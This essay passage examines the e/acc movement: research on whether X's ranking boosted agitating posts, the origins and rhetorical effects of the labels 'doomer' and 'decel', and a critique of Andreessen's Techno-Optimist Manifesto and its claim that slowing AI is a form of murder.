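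Efstratiou and colleagues are more useful on bombast, which isn't quite the same as anger. They had a language model mark tweets as "agitating" if they stirred up controversy or conflict, even without abuse, such as a tweet claiming that some politician is trying to destroy America. Accounts that posted more of these tweets reached more people in the ranked feed, after allowing for their number of followers, their politics and any contact with Musk. Humor alone was evidently not enough to gain reach. The satirical newspaper The Onion lost more viewers than any other account, reaching 43 fewer participants in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, possibly because it posts links to its own site and the ranked feed showed accounts that did this to fewer people. Both studies use the same two weeks of data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

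A later experiment gives Verdon less support. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for a week in the summer of 2024, after three days without changes. It moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms lower in some users' feeds, and added more of them to others'. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than a control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. But in an exploratory analysis, the hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. If that had also been true in 2023, a system that simply predicted engagement would have been unlikely to favor Beff's most combative posts.

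The kind of engagement may matter more than the amount. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users in the autumn of 2024. The accounts these people followed tended to express values they shared, but the posts that the ranked feed promoted tended to express values at odds with their own. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the difference. People often reply in order to object, and according to Twitter's 2023 documentation, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An AI safety researcher who replied to Beff to object may therefore have helped him more than a dozen people who only liked his post. Epstein and colleagues say that this mechanism still needs a causal test. They also found that the feed slightly demoted posts expressing "self-enhancement", a category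 that covers achievement and power, which doesn't fit e/acc well.

Posts expressing solidarity can spread too. Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, examined 62,118 Facebook posts from July 2024. Hostility toward the other party was usually the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity was a better predictor among Republicans after the shooting of Donald Trump and among Democrats after Joe Biden left the presidential race. Some of e/acc's reach may have come from messages of solidarity such as "Engineers are heroes".

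Extra reach in 2023, whatever its cause, could have had lasting effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks that summer, just as the tag was spreading. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the ranked feed ended up following conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological one. People kept following the activists they had discovered this way after they switched the ranking off, though neither feed changed how much people disliked the other party. A newcomer who found Beff through the ranked feed might likewise have kept following him.

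Together, the studies make Verdon's claim believable for insults and provocations in early 2023, but much less certain for cosmic boasting. Settling the question would require comparing the reach of Beff's loud posts with that of his calm ones. If Verdon was right, the ranking explains why the loud posts spread, but he still chose to write them.

### What the style cost

In a March 2023 audio room, Grimes told the founders, "You are freaking people out", and said their way of talking was "causing people to panic at non-profits and agitate for government regulation". She advised them to be careful because powerful people were watching. Her objection was tactical, since the founders wanted less regulation and were frightening people into demanding more. Her DJ set eight months later shows that she wasn't an enemy.

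It's difficult to tell how far she was right. The Future of Life Institute's open letter appeared that same month and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't pause voluntarily. But the letter was a response to systems like GPT-4, and its signatories had plenty of reasons to worry that were unrelated to Beff. By December, Roose was reporting that officials in Washington were warning about e/acc's growing influence, though he doesn't name the officials or link their concern to any particular rule.

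He does say that the movement took the news as "a sure sign" that "they had trolled the right people". This helps explain why a warning like Grimes's had so little effect. Telling people that they are alarming their opponents encourages them if they see that alarm as a sign of success.

New York Times columnist Ezra Klein worried about a different audience, voters, who would never see an e/acc tag in a display name but might have to live near a reactor. He shares some of e/acc's aims, as one of the most prominent advocates of building more housing and clean energy. In an October 2023 column that Mollman quotes, he described what he called reactionary futurism as "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice". He expected its contempt for so much of society to turn people against growth, though he had no survey to support this prediction.

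## "Decel" and "doomer": what the labels mean and do

Klein used the full word "decelerationist" to describe where a style of politics would lead. E/acc supporters usually wrote "decel" and meant it as an insult. Their other favourite label, "doomer", was much older than the movement, and people had used it in several other arguments before they applied it to AI.

### How "doomer" reached AI

According to Merriam-Webster's entry for *doomer*, the word once meant either someone who pronounced legal sentences, such as a judge, or a prophet of bad fortune. The modern word owes more to a message board about peak oil, the point at which world oil production begins to fall. In February 2005 a user there listed his favourite contributors and labelled each one an optimist, a moderate or a doomer. Moderates expected serious trouble that people would live through, while doomers thought it was "all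 over for the human race". Barry Popik, who collects early uses of American words, traces the board's use of "doomer" to that post and says the term was rare before then.

The grading was friendly, and some users liked being at the gloomy end. One of them started a thread that August called "Being a happy doomer". But others already heard the word as an accusation of giving up. In March 2005 a user objected when another called himself a doomer, telling him, "you are a fighter, not a doomer". The user argued that nobody who thought effort was futile would have written a book and hundreds of posts, as the man had.

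In September 2018, users of the anonymous message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon character, a man in his twenties who had stopped trying, drawn with a dark beanie and a cigarette. He was one of several mocking cartoons whose names ended in "-oomer", after "boomer".

The word also spread in the climate debate, especially after the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker in 2019 that people should stop pretending they could prevent a climate catastrophe. Campaigners often used it to criticise people who had less hope than they did. Merriam-Webster quotes the climate writer Genevieve Guenther, who has some sympathy for people who despair because the powerful seem happy to let the world burn. She advises them to call their elected officials and pressure their employers.

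In the AI debate, people began using "doomer" for the campaigners themselves. The people e/acc called doomers wrote papers, lobbied governments and signed open letters, which is roughly what Guenther was asking for. But the word still suggested hopelessness. Merriam-Webster's definition, which mentions AI as an example, says that doomers often believe nothing can be done.

An article on HumanProgress, a website that promotes optimism about progress, relies on this older meaning. It compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks advanced AI will very probably kill everyone, with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who in 1968 predicted huge famines that never came. It calls both men "fatalists". The comparison suggests that Yudkowsky's forecast will fail as Ehrlich's did, but a mistake about food supply is weak evidence about AI. "Fatalist" also describes Yudkowsky poorly, because he has spent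 two decades trying to prevent the outcome he predicts.

The label "doomer" spread well beyond e/acc. In 2023, Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* even included OpenAI's Sam Altman among its examples, quoting his 2016 remark that he had guns, gold and gas masks. By September 2026, the word was common enough for the business magazine Fortune to use it in the headline of an article about a man's resignation, Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?* (2026).

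### "Decel" and the echo of "incel"

"Decel" is short for "decelerationist", as the economist Noah Smith explained in *Don't be a decel* (Noahpinion, October 2023). It is also short for "deceleration", so a person could easily have come up with it without another word in mind.

"Decel" does rhyme with "incel", though. Incels ("involuntary celibates") are an online subculture of men who resent women for not sleeping with them. The noun entry *decel* on legost.in, a dictionary site that reuses Wiktionary data, says that "incel" either influenced the word or formed part of it, but cites no evidence about what anyone intended. Wiktionary's *-cel* at least shows that the ending was available, as people have attached it to all sorts of words as a joke since the late 2010s. One example is "theorycel", for someone keen on very abstract ideas. The best-known example in tech circles is probably "wordcel",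 a person who is better with words than with numbers or shapes.

A stronger clue is the word "safetycel", which Santiago Cortés lists beside "decel" in her December 2023 account of e/acc's vocabulary. "Safetycel" isn't short for a longer word, so whoever invented it must have added "-cel" on purpose, probably with "decel" in mind. Some people had therefore noticed the echo of "incel" by the end of 2023 and enjoyed it. Nobody seems to have identified the first person to write "decel", so we don't know whether that person intended the echo.

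The echo of "incel" matters because an incel is defined by something he lacks. In an essay about wordcels, MEL Magazine warned that it's a bad sign when people identify themselves by what they cannot do. On this pattern, a decel is someone who can't build things and resents those who can, which is close to how e/acc supporters pictured their opponents. Asparouhova writes in The New Atlantis that the face of decels in the industry would be employees of the big technology companies, whom she describes as defanged, rather than a safety researcher. This is a little awkward for e/acc, because many of its early members worked at those companies.

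Smith applied the word much more broadly, to opponents of vaccines and opponents of solar power, and called the anti-nuclear campaign of the 1970s perhaps the most successful decel movement of modern times. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* later applied it to Donald Trump, whom many accelerationists had supported. A label used for vaccine opponents, AI auditors and Trump alike is too broad to be very informative.

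### Safetyists, Luddites and degrowthers

Three other labels appear in the same arguments. One is "AI safetyists", which Asparouhova uses for people who put avoiding risk ahead of acting. She isn't especially hostile, but the "-ist" makes a field of research sound like a creed, which "safety engineer" doesn't.

The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Smith uses them to explain decels, suggesting that people living through social unrest resist any further change.

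"Degrowther" is the least accurate of the three labels in debates about AI safety. Degrowth is a movement to shrink economic activity for the sake of the environment and a fairer society. Santiago Cortés explains "decels" as "de-growthers", and Beff's slogan "degrowth is death" also equates the two, but a person can want both safety tests for AI and twice as much electricity.

The last column below is a judgment about how speakers commonly use each word, and some speakers mean less by it.

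| Label | Literal meaning | What speakers often imply |
|---|---|---|
| Decel | Wants some technology to develop more slowly | Is timid, and resents people who build things |
| Doomer | Thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe | Has given up, and will look as foolish as earlier prophets |
| Safetyist | Puts avoiding risk ahead of acting | Follows a creed |
| Luddite | Opposes a new machine | Doesn't understand it and will lose anyway |
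| Degrowther | Wants a smaller economy | Wants other people to be poorer |

### What changes when someone says "decel"

Suppose an engineer at an AI company posts, "We should test models before release." A colleague replies that the tests would take a month and wouldn't catch the failures that matter. They can now have a useful argument. The engineer can ask which failures he has in mind, or accept that a month is too long and suggest a one-week version. Either of them could be wrong, and they can check by, for example, running the tests on an old model whose faults are already known.

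Now suppose someone replies by calling her a "decel". The label is partly true in the literal sense, because any test takes time, but so does fixing bugs, and nobody calls a programmer a decel for that. The person replying hasn't addressed how long the tests would take or what they would find, and has instead attributed her proposal to her being against technology. She needs different evidence to answer a claim about her character than to defend a policy. She might list the products she has launched or say how much she loves AI. Even if this convinces everyone that she isn't against technology, they still won't know whether the tests work.

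Calling her a "doomer" would also change the subject, by attributing her proposal to a fear of human extinction. She never mentioned extinction, and perhaps she wants tests because the last model revealed customers' home addresses. A critic who calls her a doomer can explain why AI won't kill everyone and think he has answered her proposal, even though the leak hasn't been fixed.

*Some reasons to not say doomer*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that the label turns a belief that depends on arguments and evidence into a lasting fact about who a person is. It draws on the investor and essayist Paul Graham, who thinks people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity, and that this is why arguments about politics and religion go so badly. Our engineer could drop her proposal if someone showed her that the tests were useless, but once she is known as a decel,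 dropping it looks like changing sides. The people who called her a decel also have a reason not to admit that she was right.

The essay supports this with reasoning and experience, not an experiment. It also acknowledges that people's views already cluster because they tend to believe what those around them believe. Some of the hostility would therefore exist without the labels, and banning "doomer" would do little to improve a debate that takes place largely in quote-posts.

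### Four people the labels don't fit

Anthropic develops some of the most capable AI models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that such models could be extremely dangerous. Fortune (2024) reported that he supports some regulation and that the company backed a California AI bill, which the governor vetoed. The same article contrasts Amodei with Andreessen, who had called regulating AI "the foundation of a new totalitarianism" and described doomers as a cult.

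In an interview in July 2025, Amodei said he gets "very angry when people call me a doomer", and imitated a critic saying that he "wants to slow things down". Fortune (2025) connects his anger to the death of his father. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* reports that his father died in 2006 of a disease for which researchers found a better treatment a few years later, raising the recovery rate from 50% to 95%. Amodei's point was that he knows the harm slow progress can do. He wants the benefits of AI soon and also thinks it could go terribly wrong, and neither "decel" nor "doomer" describes someone who holds both views.

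Smith, however, judges decels by their effect, whatever they feel. He concedes that most wouldn't describe themselves that way, but says their attitudes end up slowing technology. By that test, some famous doomers don't qualify as decels. Salon (2024) published an argument, meant as a criticism, that people worried about AI did more to speed it up than the accelerationists did. They wrote the books and organised the conferences that made artificial general intelligence a popular idea, and many went to work for the leading AI companies. It is hard to say how fast AI would have developed without them, but if the argument is even half right, people can fear a technology without slowing it down.

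Amodei has also used the word against others. Liron Shapira, who hosts the show Doom Debates, discussed Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" in a February 2026 podcast episode, *What Dario Amodei Misses in "The Adolescence of Technology"*. Shapira said the essay defined "doomerism" as the belief that doom is inevitable and called it quasi-religious. His guest, Harlan Stewart, works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Stewart complained that Amodei didn't name the people he meant, so nobody could defend themselves. He also raised the same objection as the peak-oil user in 2005, saying that if he thought doom was inevitable he would "just be relaxing".

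Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, liked parts of the essay he was reviewing but thought Amodei was weakest when criticising people more worried than himself, and that he sometimes attacked a straw man. Amodei, whom Andreessen's side calls a doomer, uses much the same word for those people. In practice "doomer" often means "more worried than I am", so it is hard to know what someone is claiming without knowing who is speaking.

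Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defines a decel as someone who believes progress "should be deliberately slowed down". In its example sentence, from a TechCrunch article, decels still favour building new AI and just want to be more careful. An engineer who wants fast progress and mandatory testing matches the example but not the definition.

Someone who supports safety tests may think they will make progress faster in the long run, because a serious accident could lead governments to ban much more than the tests would have delayed. She could be wrong, since rules often grow and a small safety requirement may end up causing long delays. But calling her a "decel" assumes that the tests would slow progress overall, which is the point in dispute.

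TodePond's page on e/acc makes a similar objection to "decel", though not about testing. TodePond wants progress to speed up by an order of magnitude but disagrees with e/acc about its direction. Using the label "decel" assumes that technology can develop in only one direction, so anyone who wants a different one must want to slow down. But a programmer who wants ten times as much money to go into medical devices and none into chatbots is not asking for less progress.

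*AI Doomer Doublethink*, by the software engineer behind Internet of Bugs, sorts people in the AI debate into accelerationists, doomers, cheerleaders and sceptics. He counts himself among the sceptics. He rejects extinction scenarios but says AI is already causing harm, including fake sexual images of real people, court filings that cite invented cases, and faulty facial recognition. Calling him a doomer is a mistake, because he is writing against the doomers.

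Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review, describes similar views in the wider "AI ethics" camp. Like many AI safety advocates, its members favour regulation, but they tend to think that AI is progressing more slowly than people say, and some regard artificial general intelligence as science fiction or a scam. Grouping these critics with Yudkowsky lets a company whose facial recognition sends the police to the wrong man's house defend itself by saying that the risk of extinction is low, even though that doesn't answer the complaint.

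"Decel" might fit some of them better, because someone who thinks facial recognition is harmful may well want less of it. But the label omits the reason, and someone who wants police to stop using one faulty product hasn't taken a position on all of technology.

Bayeslord, an e/acc founder, supports alignment research and has praised "reliability engineering", but nobody seems to have called him a decel for it. People in e/acc who use the word have a decent answer if accused of favouritism. "Decel" is about speed, and Bayeslord wanted researchers to make AI safer without anybody slowing it down. Asparouhova explains that Bayeslord and Beff objected to letting fear be the main guide to innovation.

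Many alignment researchers hold the same position. They study how to make models do what people intend, and they don't want to pause anything. If e/acc supporters used "decel" only for people who want to slow AI down, it wouldn't apply to these researchers either. But "safetycel" is an insult for people who put safety first. To use the words fairly, a supporter would have to ask separately whether someone thinks catastrophe is likely, whether they want research on preventing it, and whether they want the law to slow AI development. Bayeslord would answer no, yes and no. Amodei's answers are harder to guess.

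### Accepting the word and refusing it

There is a reasonable case for using the labels anyway, because a movement needs short names for the people it disagrees with, and a Twitter post has no room for "people who assign a high probability to an AI catastrophe and want governments to act on it". Even *Some reasons to not say doomer* accepts that point. Stewart dislikes the word but called the fight against it "kind of a hopeless battle". He told Shapira that he sympathises with journalists who must refer quickly to a group most readers have never heard of.

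Critics can fairly say that they used "doomer" partly because the people it describes had no better name. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* recounts how these people first called themselves AI safety advocates, then moved to "AI alignment" after groups with smaller worries than extinction began using the first name. The same thing happened to the second name. Yudkowsky then coined "AI notkilleveryoneism", which is clear but unlikely to appear in a newspaper.

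Some people do put a very high probability on catastrophe. Asked for a single number, Stewart gave his p(doom) as 75%, and Shapira said his was about 50% and rising. "Doomer" doesn't seem to exaggerate how worried they are.

Shapira doesn't object to being called a doomer. He "considers himself a doomer", according to the introduction to one of his Doom Debates interviews, *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*, and he titled another episode *How an AI Doomer Sees The World* (2025). He thinks the label will work with the public. He says that when he tells people with no technical background that AI might go rogue and kill everyone, about three-quarters of them nod along. That figure is a rough impression, and some may nod out of politeness. Still, other groups have adopted unflattering names. Members of the rationalist community, which is devoted to clearer thinking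 and overlaps with AI safety, now cheerfully call themselves "rats".

By contrast, it's hard to find anyone who has reclaimed "decel". "Doomer" refers to a belief that someone might want to defend, but few people regard slowness as their cause, even when they want one thing to slow down.

One objection to "doomer" is that one man's choice to use the word doesn't bind everyone else. Shapira himself says that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI hate it and see it as a weapon against them. Stewart tries not to spread it. Obsolete reports that many people given the label would rather be known as advocates for AI safety, and that some wanted to correct what critics assume about them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a book on controlling AI, said the argument "isn't about imminence". A person can be very worried about something thirty years away, though critics often mock doomers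 for saying that superhuman AI is imminent.

People also disagree about what "doomer" means. The EA Forum essay began with the assumption that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, but guests questioned at a party gave different definitions. Neither Shapira nor Stewart meets the 80% standard. The less pessimistic of the two embraces the label and the other avoids it, so using it as a rough measure of p(doom) would rank them in the wrong order.

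A person's p(doom) can also change faster than their reputation. In his 2023 essay, Smith dismissed the fear of extinction as the screaming of "a few online 'rationalists'", and one of his readers objected that many computer scientists shared it. In March 2026 he went on Shapira's show, *Doom Debates*, to explain why his own estimate had risen tenfold, according to the episode's title. His estimate could still be small if it started out small enough, but dividing people into doomers and everyone else doesn't describe such a change well.

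The EA Forum essay suggests "AI pessimist" for someone who thinks a bad outcome is likely and "AI concerned" for someone who thinks it is possible enough to worry about. The first term isn't ideal, since the critics who call AI a scam are pessimists too. The essay favors spelling out the belief, as in "people who assign 80+% to Doom". It describes this as long-winded but argues that the extra words usefully discourage talking about people when one could be talking about their arguments.

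## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto: optimism as a style, with a list of enemies

Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is probably the best-known attack on the people e/acc called decels and doomers, though it uses neither word. He published it on his investment firm's website on October 16, 2023, three weeks before the nightclub party in San Francisco. It has about 5,200 words in fifteen parts. So many of its paragraphs are a single sentence that Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023) compared the line breaks to a poem's.

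### Lies, good news and saints

The first part, "Lies", opens with "We are being lied to." Andreessen then lists what "we are told" about technology, such as that it takes our jobs and corrupts our children. He doesn't say who tells us this and names no enemies until the thirteenth part, so until then readers can decide for themselves who is lying. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, called this opening "ur-populist".

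In the second part, "Truth", Andreessen writes, "I am here to bring the good news." "Gospel" means "good news", and much of what follows sounds like a church service. The political scientist Henry Farrell counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the essay and called it a "Nicene creed for the cult of progress", after the statement of faith that many Christians recite together.

The manifesto repeats "we believe" like a creed, which makes claims that could be checked sound as settled as shared values. Andreessen uses the phrase both for his belief "in bravery, in courage", which hardly anyone disputes, and for his belief that a market sets wages according to how much each worker adds to production, which economists have argued about for more than a century. In one place he uses it instead of reasoning, saying that he believes in competition because he believes in evolution, and in evolution because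 he believes in life.

The statistician Nate Silver ignored the essay's rhythm and assessed it as about 108 separate statements. He agreed with 84% of them and thought others were exaggerated. But he objected to accelerationism where AI might threaten human survival, the issue that mattered most to the people Andreessen was attacking.

The last part lists 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". Andreessen promises that anyone who reads their work "will become a Techno-Optimist". The saints include Adam Smith, Andy Warhol and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. The list is in alphabetical order by first name, so @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, two men whose names the public didn't yet know, may come first because of the "@" sign rather than as an honour.

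Andreessen took less from these two saints than their position suggests. He endorses "accelerationism" by name and shares Beff's enthusiasm for energy, markets and variance, but he leaves out the thermodynamics and the will of the universe. He also says the "techno-capital machine" may be "the most pro-human thing there is", whereas Beff's notes state that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life.

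### Twelve phrases in quotation marks

In "The Enemy", Andreessen writes, "Our enemies are not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He says a "mass demoralization campaign" has been running for six decades under various names, and lists twelve of them in quotation marks. The first is "existential risk", and others include "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management".

These phrases cover very different activities. A trust and safety worker may spend the day removing scams from a website, and every investor does some risk management. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) pointed out that Andreessen's firm had a written code of ethics and that he sat on the board of Meta, which employed many people in trust and safety. Axios took the quotation marks as a hint that he didn't object to the concepts. That reading is charitable, and Andreessen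 doesn't say which version of risk management he would accept.

The physicist Mark Buchanan, himself an optimist about technology, defended sustainability by pointing to research on safer plastics and better recycling. Chemists doing that research are inventing technology to solve a material problem, as Andreessen recommends, yet he lists sustainability as an enemy.

The manifesto follows the twelve phrases with a dozen or so sentences beginning "Our enemy is". Nearly everybody opposes some of these enemies, such as corruption and monopolies. Others are hard to think of as ideas, because Andreessen describes them in ways that fit only people. He writes of institutions "frantically trying to justify their ongoing funding" and experts who are "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable".

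He then says that these ideas have "captured" people, who suffer from bitterness and rage and need help to escape a "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". This fits badly with the essay's opening complaint about being lied to, because liars know that what they say is false, while captured people believe it. Either description lets him avoid considering that his opponents might be right. The essay is also supposed to reject resentment and "victim mentality", but it opens with that complaint and blames a campaign for the industry's low morale.

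*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) scored texts by AI executives for balance, from 0 (completely one-sided) to 0.5 (perfectly balanced). Both of Andreessen's texts were extremely one-sided in technology's favour. Readers don't expect a manifesto to be balanced, but Andreessen's profession alone doesn't explain his score, since a 2022 text by Hemant Taneja, another venture capitalist, was remarkably balanced.

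### Optimism without a forecast

The Techno-Optimist Manifesto includes the line "We are the apex predator; the lightning works for us", which gives the reader a feeling of power without predicting anything. An optimistic forecast such as "AI will halve the time it takes to develop a new drug by 2030" is different because people can check in 2030 whether it came true. Optimism of the manifesto line's kind is an aesthetic, a mood carried by rhythm, images and heroic vocabulary, and a person can adopt it without expecting any particular thing to happen.

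The rhythm is easiest to hear in a passage about problems. "We had a problem of darkness, so we invented electric lighting", Andreessen writes, and he gives five more examples in the same form, including cold and indoor heating, before adding, "We have a problem of poverty, so we invent technology to create abundance." The first six sentences name actual inventions or advances, which prepares the reader to hear the seventh as another success, though it names only a hope.

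Andreessen thinks the population could reach 50 billion or more and that our descendants will live in the stars, but he gives no dates for these predictions. The artist Ben Grosser showed how much of the essay is chant-like repetition by making a redacted version, Andreessen and Grosser's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He removed most of the words and left "growth", "more" and "markets" repeating down the page. Grosser chose which words to keep, so his version is a parody rather than a measurement, but all the words in it are Andreessen's.

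The manifesto's most openly aesthetic passage adapts the Futurist manifesto of 1909, by the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. Andreessen writes that beauty exists only in struggle and that technology must be "a violent assault on the forces of the unknown". In Marinetti's version, poetry must be the assault, so Andreessen is applying a theory of art to engineering. He says he is paraphrasing "a manifesto of a different time and place" and doesn't name Marinetti in the passage, but he includes him in the manifesto's list of saints. Marinetti later co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto, which drew critics' attention. Borrowing his sentence doesn't make Andreessen a fascist, but it suggests that he wanted technology to be thrilling as well as useful.

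People with quite different beliefs shared the mood. Dodds interviewed two of them in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*. Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer, thought that building AI was "literally in line with" the thermodynamic will of the universe. Nick Davidov, an investor, was uninterested in the theology and saw e/acc as a way of solving problems "here and now". Davidov worried that people in countries such as Pakistan would soon lose their jobs to AI, whereas Andreessen writes that job growth "can continue forever".

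Augustus Doricko, a 23-year-old whom Julia Steinberg interviewed for The Free Press, had recently converted to Eastern Orthodox Christianity and said that God drove him to build. He was named after the emperor Augustus, and on his nineteenth birthday he was upset that he hadn't lived up to the name. His company tries to make rain by putting chemicals into clouds. For him, e/acc meant that "the world can be better rather than worse", and he called it a revolt by his generation against a "death cult". Pandey and Doricko disagree about what runs the universe, but the same e/acc style could suit them both.

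Near the end, Andreessen quotes a respectable argument for this kind of optimism. The physicist David Deutsch says we have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open and depends on what we do. On this view, optimism is a resolve to try. A founder whose company will probably fail still has to work as if it might succeed. But an open future is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim that the techno-capital machine "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward", or with e/acc's slogans about an unstoppable engine.

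### The movement's pictures

E/acc supporters conveyed a similar mood in pictures. According to Steinberg, the movement's logo is an exponential curve designed by Will DePue, who worked at OpenAI. Beff ran a merchandise shop whose homepage read "our civilizational destiny lies among the stars". Dodds mentions hoodies printed with a stylised exponential graph. People are less likely to ask what such a curve measures, or how far the data go, when they see it on a hoodie than in a report.

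The pictures became more official as the movement grew. In the tweet that Know Your Meme records, a flag was only a joke, but by December 2023 Steinberg was reporting that the movement had one.

In duncan.co's *Digital Renaissance*, Duncan Rawlinson offers prints that combine his photography with Syd Steyerhart's "acc/deco" aesthetic, and says they capture the essence of e/acc. "Acc/deco" is presumably a pun on art deco, the style of many skyscrapers of the 1920s and 1930s. Andreessen has similar taste. He writes of the "eros" of the train, the electric light and the skyscraper before adding the microchip and the rocket. Although e/acc is devoted to the future, it borrowed a lot from the past, perhaps because people were already used to finding it thrilling.

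Written accounts of e/acc's images mention curves, flags and stars much more often than muscular heroes or sunlit cities. The heroes appear mostly in the movement's writing. Andreessen titles one section of his manifesto "Becoming Technological Supermen" and urges readers to conquer dragons.

### How hope becomes hostility

Andreessen joins the hope to the hostility in two sentences. He says that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The argument needs roughly these steps:

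1. AI will save many lives, and it will save them sooner if people develop it faster.
2. Developing it faster won't cost more lives than it saves.
3. People who delay a life-saving technology are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented, much as a murderer is responsible for a victim's death.
4. Therefore, people who urge delay are urging something like murder, and others may treat them as enemies.

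Many people who worry about AI accept the first premise. Andreessen defended the third in an interview soon after the essay appeared. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis told him that the line had bothered some readers, though Pethokoukis himself thought it was obviously true. Andreessen stood by the line and appealed to the economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the seen and the unseen: people notice the harm a technology does but not the benefits they lose by doing without it. He said the unseen deaths were as serious as deaths from someone "picking up a gun and shooting somebody".

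Bastiat's point is a good reason to count those deaths, but it doesn't make anyone a murderer. A doctor who withholds an untested drug may lose patients it would have saved. Their deaths were preventable, but we don't call her a murderer, because she was trying to protect her patients and couldn't have known the drug would work.

Andreessen could drop the word "murder", though, and still have a strong case against delay. That case depends mainly on the second premise. Suppose that AI will one day prevent ten million deaths a year, about a sixth of all deaths in the world, and that a year of safety testing would postpone this by a year. Ten million people would die because of the delay. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill eight billion, or 800 times as many. On a simple count of expected deaths, the testing would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of that catastrophe by more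 than one in 800.

Someone who thinks the testing wouldn't reduce the chance at all, because the danger is imaginary or the tests couldn't detect it, should side with Andreessen. It's also reasonable to distrust sums like this one, since a tiny probability multiplied by eight billion can justify almost any delay. But the disagreement is about the second premise, and the manifesto contains no argument for it. (Andreessen had argued against fears of AI that June, in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World".) Without that premise, anyone who expects AI to kill people could just as well call every acceleration a form of murder.

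In 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, the writer Brian Merchant said most people don't want Google to disappear but do want "more say in how these technologies affect their lives". Andreessen's argument leaves these people out. For example, a nurse who wants to be consulted before her hospital buys a diagnostic system hasn't asked anyone to slow down AI. The article also noted that venture capitalists stand to gain most from limiting the conversation about AI. They do, but Andreessen could have a financial interest in his conclusion and still be right.

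### Fast in mood, slow in practice

Ezra Klein criticized this style as "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice" in the same month as the manifesto. By "affect" he meant the feeling the style conveys. He made the criticism, in a column that Mollman quotes, because of the style's "withering contempt" for so much of society.

Nuclear power shows why he might be right. Andreessen wants the thousand reactors that Richard Nixon called for in 1973, and writes that "we can now, anytime we decide we want to". But a reactor needs a licence from officials, safety studies by experts and some patience from people who live nearby, and Andreessen has called the officials and experts the enemy.

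Andreessen told Pethokoukis that the essay was "very much aimed at" elites, because ordinary people already like technology. He pointed out that they buy smartphones, and recalled a survey in which trust in big technology companies had fallen only from about 72 to 70 during a supposed crisis. This partly answers Klein, who was worried about the public, but people can trust the company that made their phone and still object to a nearby reactor. Andreessen also said that elites matter because they "set policy" and can "cause progress to stop", which seems like a reason to persuade them.

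Andreessen told Pethokoukis that he writes when he reaches "a boiling point" and that critics were demoralizing the founders he works with. An essay that insults those critics could encourage the founders even if it annoys officials in Washington, so he may not have been trying to persuade anyone.

Grimes gave e/acc's founders a similar warning before Klein did. In March 2023, she told them that their fear of regulation might become "a self-fulfilling prophecy" (diyhpl.us, *grimes v. e/acc*, 2023), which used their own theory of hyperstition against them.

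At least one senior official criticised the movement by name. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told a defence conference that "effective acceleration" was something "we can't embrace" with AI because it was "too dangerous". But she objected to the idea of breaking things with AI, not to the movement's tone, and President Biden had issued his executive order on AI safety in October, too soon for the manifesto to have caused it. 404 Media later argued that accelerationists had got a "decel president" by backing Donald Trump. Even if that is true, they would have slowed technology by choosing the wrong ally, not by alienating the public as Klein expected. Klein's prediction is plausible, but nobody has shown that the movement's contempt for critics prevented any reactor or data centre from being built.

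### Can a mood replace a plan?

Another complaint is that the manifesto excites readers but gives them nothing to do. A critic in downes.ca's *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* asked how long people are supposed to "clap-and-wait" while Andreessen tries to solve the climate crisis through his investments. The critic had heard similar promises in the 1990s, when technology optimists said growth would benefit everyone.

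Levin (2024), in *For Whom Shall We Build?*, was much friendlier and praised Andreessen for denouncing despair and passivity, but noticed that Andreessen had become more abstract. In "It's Time to Build" (April 2020), Andreessen had called for a return to building the infrastructure for a prosperous future, while the manifesto was mainly a statement of principles. A shared mood doesn't settle the question in Levin's title, because two people can be equally keen to build and disagree completely about who should benefit.

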